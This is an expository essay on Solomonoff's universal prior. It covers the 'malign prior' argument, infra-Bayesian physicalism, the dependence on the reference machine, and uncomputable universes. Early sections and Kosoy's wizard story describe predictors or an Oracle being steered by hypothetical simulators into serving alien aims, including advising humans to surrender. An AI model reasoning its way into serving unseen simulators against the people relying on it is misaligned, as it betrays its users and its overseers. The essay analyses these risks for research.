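The inhabitants of a universe computed by a program can't see what the program prints, because in the usual machines the output tape has no effect on the working tapes where their universe is computed. For every reading rule that prints a 1 for a live cell, an equally short rule prints a 0 for the same cell. Critics conclude that the inhabitants can't know which message they are sending.

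Christiano replies that the inhabitants don't need to know how the program reads their cells. Suppose they write the predictor's record with live cells for 1s. A program that reads live cells as 0s prints the opposite of the record and fails at the first symbol. Only programs that match the inhabitants' guess remain, so having to guess reduces their weight by about one bit, or a factor of two. They can also write the record in many places at once. Christiano compares the total weight of the reading rules they could control with that of the rules that happen to read an ordinary camera on Earth, and he expects the inhabitants to have a large advantage.

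Timing is another obstacle, because a simple rule might start reading long before life evolves. Xu replies that a camera on Earth also starts late, and that some very large numbers have short descriptions, so specifying a late start needn't take many bits. If a rule reads a cell at every step, the inhabitants can compute the whole message beforehand and then send it quickly, provided their physics lets them control a cell that fast.

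### Whether anyone would bother

The inhabitants could use their computers for other things they value. To know which records matter, they might have to simulate entire histories of other universes in great detail. Xu suggests that they could do most of this computation once and use the results for many targets.

Christiano adds that the inhabitants could use fewer resources by acting with a probability of only 1%, which takes about 7 bits. The critic objects that acting at random reduces the benefit as well as the resources used. A pair of shoes that isn't worth $100 is still not worth $100 if you have only a 1% chance of buying it. Christiano answers that influence isn't proportional to weight. If simulation programs outweigh the direct hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9% of the total weight, and halving their weight reduces this share only to 99.8%.

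Civilizations with different aims might also cancel out one another's influence on the predictor. Xu replies that one very simple universe could outweigh the rest. If 100 universes had equal weight, each could act with 1% probability and expect a hundredth of the gains. But this assumes that civilizations with no contact would settle on the same arrangement.

A predictor could also make itself a poor target. Xu suggests using precise historical data to determine the reference machine, so that nobody could identify it without simulating that history exactly. If everyone avoided the universal prior because of this argument, simulators would have no decisions to influence through it and so no reason to try.

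### Predictors that only approximate the prior

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't, strictly speaking, use it or simulate anyone who does. It is then unclear what it means for them to search for universes where someone uses the prior.

Cole Wyeth, who had doubted the argument, gave it more credit in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Solomonoff's method does not assume that the predictor is a physical thing inside the universe it predicts, although any predictor we could build would be. Wyeth thinks this omission is a mistake that might allow the predictor to be manipulated, but still has many reservations about whether the argument works. A commenter on Wyeth's post expects the argument to fail once someone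 tries to make it precise, and notes that it may not apply to the approximation a real machine would use.

An approximation that penalizes computing time might be safer, since it would give little weight to programs that wait for life to evolve. However, in a comment on Xu's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the universal prior isn't the source of the problem, because the same danger faces any reasoner that prefers simple explanations, treats hypotheses as claims about its own observations, and is intelligent enough to work out what kinds of civilizations simple universes contain. Such a reasoner doesn't have to run these universes to estimate what their inhabitants would probably do.

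Another commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this kind. Kosoy replied that this might change if the simulation hypothesis were the only explanation for the exact values of physical constants. Nobody has used the hypothesis to explain those values.

### A simpler argument about simulations

Matolcsi thinks the universal prior makes the worry look more technical than it is. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) describes a hypothetical conflict with aliens in which humanity asks a superintelligent Oracle whether humanity's president will approve of the decision ten years later if humans go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in to the aliens' demands. All the ordinary evidence favors war.

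The Oracle reasons that decisions this important are rare in unsimulated reality, but that a civilization could easily run millions of simulations of an Oracle facing one, so it is probably in such a simulation. It also judges that the aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values, so its simulators probably want the aliens to win. They would therefore show it an approving president if it advised surrender. The Oracle honestly predicts approval, and the humans surrender.

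This version counts simulations and ignores program lengths. Matolcsi uses the universal prior only for an infinite universe, where there may be infinitely many copies of the Oracle both inside and outside simulations. The prior weights these copies by description length instead of counting them. The simulators then need only one simulation, rather than millions, if it has a short address in a universe with simple laws.

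Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was asking for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose simulated Oracles outnumber unsimulated ones by a million to one, but a decision made outside a simulation affects a trillion times as much. The unsimulated case should then count a million times as much as all the simulated ones combined. Matolcsi thinks he was probably in a short simulation himself while writing about simulations, and he sees a decent chance that a farewell message will appear in the sky. But he would turn down a $100 bet on seeing it, because the money would be worthless if the simulation then ended.

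This is a good reason to act as though the world were unsimulated when the stakes are much higher if it is. It doesn't help a predictor forecast what it will see next, because the odds are still a million to one.

### Hypotheses without an address

Kosoy attributes the problem to the address and illustrates this with a story. A being with no memories wakes in a circle of wizards, who have summoned it to save their world. It discovers the world's simple laws, but these don't explain why it is this being and not a milkmaid or a clump of water. A simulation hypothesis does, because simulators would have chosen to simulate the being that everyone relies on. They could also write its observations in places that are easy to specify in their own universe. The being concludes that it is in a simulation and starts to serve the simulators.

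Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), use the term "bridge rules" for the part of a hypothesis that locates an observer and translates physical states into observations. They suspect that these rules take more bits to specify than the laws of physics. Hutter's estimate of 111 bits covers only which person the observer is, not how to turn field states into camera pixels.

Some events are simple in an observer's data but complicated in physics. If someone throws a towel over the camera, for example, every pixel turns black. A hypothesis about the data could say that everything changes after an all-black image. This exception might take only 20 bits to specify, so a predictor that used such hypotheses would give a chance of about one in a million that covering the camera changes the laws of physics.

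Their alternative is a hypothesis about both physics and mathematics that does not specify the observer's location. They derive which computations the universe runs, and the observer is one of those computations.

In this theory, a hypothesis can allow a set of probability distributions rather than just one, without assigning a probability to each. An agent judges an action by the worst expected result the set allows. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes these beliefs as a generalization of credal sets, the sets of distributions used in imprecise probability.

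The generalization is necessary because a reasoner who is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 can't ask how the world would differ if the answer were 5. To determine whether physics runs a program, the theory compares the physical states that would follow from different outputs, so it has to treat the program's output as uncertain.

### One program and a lamp

Suppose a program prints 1 if the millionth digit of π is even and 0 if it is odd. According to one hypothesis, a machine runs the program and lights a green lamp for 1 or a red lamp for 0, but lights the wrong lamp a tenth of the time.

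| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Shared by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

Kosoy and Appel start with two sets. One contains the possible computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program. With only one program, there are two such universes, "the output is 0" and "the output is 1". The other set contains the possible physical states, here "red" and "green". The hypothesis is a joint belief about both. It gives the probability of each physical state for each output, as in the table, but no probabilities for the output itself.

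Their central definition, the bridge transform, extends this belief to include which outputs are consistent with the physical facts. If only 0 is consistent, the facts determine the output, which means the program has run. If both outputs are consistent, the program may not have run.

The transform limits how much probability can go to cases that leave both outputs open. If we change the outputs in all these cases in any way and keep the lamps as they were, the original hypothesis must still allow the result. These cases therefore have to fit within both columns of probabilities. Their red and green parts can each be at most 0.1, which gives them a total probability of at most 0.2, so the program has run with a probability of at least 0.8.

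If the lamp were always accurate, the two columns would have nothing in common, and the program would certainly have run. The columns would be identical if the lamp did not depend on the program, and the hypothesis would then not determine whether the program ran.

In this theory, an agent is also a program, which takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action. A history counts as a real memory only if physics has run the agent's program on every earlier stage of it. The same transform determines if this has happened, whether the physical states are lamps or quantum fields, and it doesn't require the location of the computation.

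### What happens to the simulation hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel say their framework solves the problems they find in observer-based hypotheses, including manipulation by simulators. In the illustrative table, the framework removes the 1,000 bits that the direct hypothesis needs to find and read the data. The simulators then gain nothing by writing their message in an easily specified place.

But the framework still gives simpler laws more weight. If our laws take 16,000 bits and a universe that simulates us takes 112, the simulating universe keeps that advantage. Kosoy's story avoids this problem by assuming that the world's own laws are simple and that a simulation doesn't explain them any better. The framework therefore seems to help only to the extent that the simulators' advantage comes from the address. Kosoy and Appel have not yet proved that their agents learn faster or make fewer errors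 than observer-based ones.

In UDASSA, the weights of addresses determine which of several copies you should expect to be, so a predictor that gives up the address also loses this way of forming expectations. Kosoy and Appel's theory specifies which copies exist but not which one you will find yourself to be. They suggest that a person may need an additional theory to predict this, and such a theory could bring back something very like an address.

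### Why more computation can never be worse

The bridge transform can show with certainty that a program runs, but never that it doesn't. Even if the lamp doesn't depend on the program, some finer detail of the universe might. Kosoy and Appel therefore always allow that physics might run more programs than the known facts require.

Suppose running a certain program causes great suffering, and an agent assigns a loss of 10 to any universe that runs it and 0 to any that doesn't. The agent judges each action by its worst case, which always includes this program, so it expects a loss of 10 whatever it does. Its wish to prevent the suffering therefore can't affect its choices. Only preferences that never count an extra computation as bad can affect them, a restriction Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

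For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, the principle makes death the worst possible outcome. An additional copy can never make things worse, and when there are several copies, the best-off one determines the loss. Many people would disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing.

Kosoy and Appel think the most plausible explanation is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, because evolution never required us to see our minds as ordinary computations. They also consider that the formalism may be wrong, or that an agent can never be sure death is the end and might expect something better than the worst. Their last option is to accept the principle and its odd consequences. About a year later, in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection. The theory remained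 her best guess, though every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

### Observers on different branches

A 2024 post, *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, applies the theory to a simple quantum model. An agent with a memory tape measures its surroundings, and the two evolve together without collapse. The hypothesis uses the Born rule probabilities for each measurable quantity but makes no assumption about how the values of different quantities are correlated. The bridge transform then gives beliefs about which versions of the agent, with which memories, the universe runs.

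The result resembles the Everett interpretation, because versions of the agent with different memories can coexist. The theory assigns probabilities to sets of branches, and its statistical predictions match those of textbook quantum mechanics. Unlike Christiano's procedure A, it doesn't single out one kind of configuration as the classical one. But it assumes the Born rule for each measurable quantity, so it doesn't explain why squared amplitudes should be probabilities.

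## How much depends on the choice of machine

Kosoy and Appel's theory removes the observer's address from the comparison, but it still measures laws in bits of program length, as Hutter's rule, UDASSA and Müller's theory do. Program length is defined only relative to a reference machine. The invariance theorem limits the effect of the choice of machine to a constant, which can be ignored for many purposes in computer science but often matters when a predictor compares two physical theories.

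### Two machines and one record

On machine A, the one used so far, Theory 1's law takes 500 bits and Theory 2's takes 580. Suppose a 200-bit translation program lets another machine simulate A, and a second program of the same length lets A simulate that machine. Each law's length on the other machine is then within 200 bits of its length on A, so Theory 1's law could take 300 to 700 bits there and Theory 2's could take 380 to 780. The theorem therefore allows Theory 1's 80-bit advantage to grow to as much as 480 bits or become a disadvantage of up to 320 bits.

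A 200-bit difference in description length between two machines would hardly matter for a record of a billion symbols. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that as a record grows, its description lengths per symbol on any two fixed machines converge. But the description of the laws of physics doesn't get longer as the record does. In the discussion of *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, a commenter objected that the constant difference between machines is large enough to make the theory consistent with almost any laws we might have observed.

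One can easily design a machine that reverses a ranking. Machine B starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 1, B runs its built-in instruction for Theory 1 and takes the chance events from the rest of the input. If the bit is 0, it treats the rest of the input exactly as machine A would. B is universal because it can run any of A's programs with one extra bit. Suppose two predictors weigh the record from the earlier example, which has a probability of 2^-100 under Theory 1 and 2^-10 under Theory 2.

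| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Theory 1: law + chance | 500 + 100 = 600 bits | 1 + 100 = 101 bits |
| Theory 2: law + chance | 580 + 10 = 590 bits | 581 + 10 = 591 bits |
| Odds | 2^10 to 1 for Theory 2 | 2^490 to 1 for Theory 1 |

Both predictors have the same evidence, follow Bayes's rule and give short programs more weight, yet each is almost certain that the other is wrong.

Müller gives the example of a string of a million coin tosses in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. An ordinary machine almost certainly gives such a string a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. A machine with the string built in can print it from a one-bit program, so it gives the string a probability of at least one half. Sterkenburg writes that the gap between two machines chosen after the sequence is fixed can be "literally anything".

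One response is to insist on choosing the machine before seeing the evidence. Someone who built a million-bit string into a machine in advance would almost certainly pick the wrong string, and would lose only about one bit as a result. But nobody today can choose a machine without any knowledge of physics. Programming languages have arithmetic built in, and their designers already knew how useful it is for describing the world.

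### What evidence repairs

Neth considers a record of ten 0s. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s. On what he calls a "gruesome" machine, the switching program is shorter, and someone who uses that machine may expect the next symbol to be a 1. If a 0 arrives instead, it rules out that program. The machine may also give high weight to programs that switch after twenty 0s, or after a thousand, but the weights of all these programs have a finite total. It can't give high weight to every such program, so its user will come to expect more 0s if they keep arriving.

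Neth explains why this happens in general. The universal priors for any two machines dominate each other, so any event with zero probability under one has zero probability under the other. A theorem proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962 then implies that, with probability 1 under either prior, the largest disagreement between the two predictors about any event shrinks to zero as their shared record grows. The predictors never come to agree on some sequences, but these sequences have total probability zero under both priors.

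Convergence can take a long time. Suppose Theory 2 is right, and each new observation provides an average of one bit of evidence for it. The predictor with machine B will need about 490 more observations to reach even odds between the theories, whereas the predictor with machine A already favors Theory 2.

The predictor with machine B can make very bad forecasts from today onward even though its prior always gives a record at least half the probability that A's prior gives it. That guarantee applies to the whole record, counted from the first symbol. Because machine B has Theory 1 built in, its prior gave the record so far a much higher probability than A's prior did, and the predictor may lose all of that advantage in its later predictions without violating the guarantee.

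### Theories that evidence cannot separate

The convergence theorem compares the probabilities of observations. It doesn't apply to the odds between two theories that predict the same observations, since evidence never changes those odds.

Suppose a program on machine A needs 50 extra bits to collapse the quantum state, while machine B collapses it automatically and needs 20 extra bits to keep all the branches. If the programs with and without collapse give the same predictions, a predictor using A will always favor the Everett interpretation by 2^50 to 1, and one using B will always favor collapse by 2^20 to 1. The two predictors can disagree this way even if they agree about every experiment anyone ever does. The same applies to rival theories about regions too distant to see, or about what happens after the last observer has died.

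Evidence also can't correct the weight of a universe that the predictor will never observe. This matters a great deal to someone who thinks the other universes exist in proportion to their original weights, or who cares about them in that proportion, but not to someone who treats the weights as beliefs about a single real world, since they can discard laws that the evidence refutes.

In the earlier counterfactual mugging example, two laws started with equal weight, and paying $100 under one law to gain $10,000 under the other was worth $4,950 on average. On a machine where the refuted law takes 10 more bits to describe than the surviving one, the refuted law has only 1/1,025 of their combined weight. Paying then loses about $90 on average, so the same person should refuse. No later observation could show which machine was the right one.

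The problem is worse if the predictor also chooses actions, because its choices affect what evidence it gets. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal prior over computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a prior that keeps AIXI following that policy.

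Most of this prior's weight goes to an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy, but gives it zero reward forever after the first departure. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this environment predicts exactly what the ordinary mixture of environments predicts, so experience never reduces its share. If that share is about 99.9% and rewards range from 0 to 1, AIXI expects less than 0.001 from any departure, so it keeps following the policy whenever it expects more than 0.001 from doing so. An agent rewarded for correct predictions could get stuck with a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

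The machine behind this prior needs only about 10 extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs, so even a short translation program doesn't guarantee sensible behavior. Leike and Hutter say that adding deliberate exploration can reduce the problem, but the known method requires actions the agent expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next symbol no matter what it predicted.

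### The search for a natural machine

Averaging over all universal machines would avoid choosing one, but it requires assigning each machine a probability. As with Tegmark's structures, infinitely many machines can't all have the same positive probability.

Müller tries to derive these probabilities from how easily machines imitate one another. The machine with a million random bits built in can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, while the ordinary machine needs the whole million-bit string to imitate the rigged one. Müller imagines feeding random bits to a universal computer, where each bit may make it behave like a different computer on the rest of its input. If this random walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, computers that are hard to imitate would appear rarely, and the frequencies could serve as weights that don't depend on the starting machine.

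Müller proves that the walk has no such frequencies. He constructs an endless chain of universal computers in which computer number i turns into the next one with probability 1 − 2^-i. The probability of moving along the chain forever is at least

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …,

which is about 0.29. The walk can therefore wander off and never return, and no computer gets a positive share in the long run. He compares the chain to a computer virus, because each member mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

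Stable frequencies exist for some restricted families of computers. In Müller's example, a chosen word in the input resets every computer in the family to the same home computer. The frequencies then depend on the word and the home computer, which are also arbitrary choices.

Müller also gives a more general reason for the failure. Suppose physicists encode the possible states of a box of gas as strings. They could list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way around, and a program could translate between the two encodings. Relabeling the outputs of all computers in this way doesn't change which computers imitate which. A machine-independent probability would therefore have to give a string the same value as every string that a relabeling could turn it into. There are infinitely many of these, so the value would have to be zero. Müller concludes that all attempts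 to eliminate the dependence on the machine must fail. In his later theory, he accepts this and counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds on every machine.

The argument shows that the mathematics of computation doesn't single out an encoding, but someone could have other reasons for preferring one. Leike and Hutter discuss allowing only machines that have short translations to and from a trusted reference machine. This would limit how much two predictors using allowed machines could disagree at the start. But it wouldn't exclude every bad prior, because the machine that keeps AIXI following a simple policy can have short translations in both directions. The rule also just shifts the choice to the reference machine, as Leike and Hutter point out. Choosing the machine on which known physics has the shortest program would use the evidence twice, first to set the prior and then to update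 it.

Asked about this in the discussion of *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano said he had no idea how to choose the machine. He hoped to come across a good argument for one someday, but it wasn't clear to him why such an argument would exist.

### Whether the prior supports Occam's razor

If simplicity depends on the machine, this raises the question of how much the theory relies on simplicity. Sterkenburg's *Occam's data-compressor* sets out the usual argument for Occam's razor, which is that predictors of a certain type prefer simplicity and are reliable in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity is reliable.

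He objects that these predictors are reliable because of a different property, dominance, which the convergence theorems require. Dominance only means that every computable hypothesis gets some positive weight. The weights needn't follow program length on any machine chosen in advance.

If input bits come from a loaded coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.9, the three-bit program 111 has more weight (about 0.73) than the one-bit program 0 (0.1). Yet feeding loaded coin tosses to all suitable universal machines produces the same collection of priors as feeding them fair ones. Any prior in the collection can therefore be described as favoring short programs on one machine, or as favoring programs with many 1s on another. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg concludes that the supposed preference for simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness,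 roughly that the patterns in the data are computable.

A weak form of Occam's razor holds on any machine. Infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum only if they shrink toward zero, so hypotheses that come late enough in the list must be improbable. But this doesn't determine which hypotheses should come early, and the comparison of Theories 1 and 2 depends on the order near the beginning of the list.

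### Approximations that may never agree

Neth's dilemma concerns predictors that someone could run. Defenders of the universal prior answer the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by pointing out that the predictions converge. They answer the objection that it is uncomputable by offering computable approximations. Neth argues that these answers conflict, because two approximations may never converge.

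His argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable predictor, a program can run it and, at each step, output whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability, with a fixed rule for ties. The predictor never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero.

Each computable predictor thus has a blind spot, but different predictors can have different ones. For a predictor that always gives 0 and 1 equal odds, the blind spot can be the sequence of all 0s. Another computable predictor might start with a positive weight on that sequence. After a million 0s, the first will still give the next 0 a probability of one half, while the second will give it a probability close to 1. More sophisticated approximations would learn a pattern this simple, but they have blind spots elsewhere.

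If one predictor gives positive probability to something the other rules out, the convergence theorem does not apply. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that such a predictor must give some probability to polarization, in which the two move toward complete disagreement as they see the same evidence. One could prevent this by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but they would then all rule out some computable sequence in advance, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid.

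Approximations can still be useful, since two sensible ones may agree about everything people actually observe. But whether more data will settle any disagreement between them then depends on the approximations and the data, and no theorem guarantees that it will.

### Universes that no computer can produce

Every universal machine leaves out universes whose laws no program can approximate. Tegmark's restriction to computable structures would mean that they don't exist, while Schmidhuber's wider machine classes include some of them. Dai objected that a predictor that gives such universes zero weight could never recognize one, whatever evidence it saw.

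Suppose a box prints the binary digits of Omega, Chaitin's halting probability. Up to a constant factor, the universal prior gives the first n digits a probability of 2^-n, the same as it would give a record of n fair coin tosses. The hypothesis that the box prints Omega gives them a probability of 1. If a predictor starts with a weight of 2^-1000 on that hypothesis, then after 1,100 correct digits the hypothesis outweighs the coin-toss explanation by roughly 2^100 to 1. If the starting weight is zero, it stays zero however many correct digits the box prints.

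The box's owner couldn't prove the predictor wrong, because a program can store any finite list of digits, so a computable explanation always remains, however long. The objection is that a reasonable person would at some point stop believing that the digits come from a stored list, and a predictor using the universal prior can't.

The usual reply is that only computable predictions matter to a computable observer. Sterkenburg gives a precise version. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that arrives incurs a loss of log2(1/p) bits. If a mixture of all computable predictors gives one of them an initial weight of 2^-100, the mixture's total loss will never exceed that predictor's by more than 100 bits. This holds for every record, even one from an uncomputable source.

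So the mixture may fail on Omega's digits, but every computable rival fails too. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, and tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. Another point in the reply's favor is that no computable observer could confirm that the box was printing Omega, because this would require knowing Omega's digits, and such an observer can calculate only a limited number of them.

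Sterkenburg points out a flaw in this reply. The best predictor, the mixture, is itself uncomputable, so it is excluded if only computable predictors are allowed. Putnam's construction shows that no computable predictor can replace it, since each one fails on some computable sequence.

The universal prior also succeeds on some uncomputable patterns. One is the noise in Schmidhuber's example, which records whether each program in a fixed list halts. If we know how many of the first million programs halt, we can reproduce the first million entries by running the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, because the rest never will. The count takes about 20 bits, so even with the instructions, the million entries might have a description of a few hundred bits. The prior would then give a probability below one half to at most a few hundred of the correct entries. But these predictions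 require exact values of the prior, which no program can calculate.

Someone who uses approximations instead must decide when to stop improving each one. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable and has a blind spot. If no program can make it, a computable observer can't use the method.

The reply also concerns only forecasts. A commenter on *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* pointed out that a prior based on universal machines seems to ignore the copies of you in uncomputable worlds. If those copies have the same record as you, leaving them out may not affect any prediction you could calculate. It would still matter to someone who thinks they exist and cares what happens to them.

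### A prior over all of mathematics

One remedy is to measure the length of definitions instead of programs. Omega has a short definition, although no program can print it, so such a prior would give it substantial weight. The prior would still not cover every mathematical structure, because nearly all real numbers have no definition in any given language. A universe with one of these numbers as a physical constant would get no weight.

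Even a prior limited to sequences that a language can define can't itself be defined in that language if it gives every one of them positive weight.

1. The language can then also define a sequence in which each symbol is the one the prior considers less likely.
2. Because this sequence has a definition, the prior must give it some positive weight.
3. Each of its symbols has a probability of at most one half, so the first n symbols together have a probability of at most 2^-n.
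4. For large enough n, this is less than the positive weight of the whole sequence, which is impossible.

This is Putnam's construction again, with "definable" in place of "computable". A richer language can define the prior, but it can also define the sequence that the prior misses. A new prior that covers that sequence requires a still richer language. Sterkenburg describes the same pattern for machines that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. At every level of the standard hierarchy of such machines, no predictor at that level covers everything at that level.

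A related difficulty is that deciding what a definition picks out requires knowing which statements of the language are true, and Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently rich language can't define its own truth. In set theory, for example, a number can be defined as "1 if the continuum hypothesis is true, and 0 otherwise". The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and the standard axioms, if consistent, neither prove nor refute it. The definition is short, but the axioms don't determine whether its weight should go to 1 or to 0.
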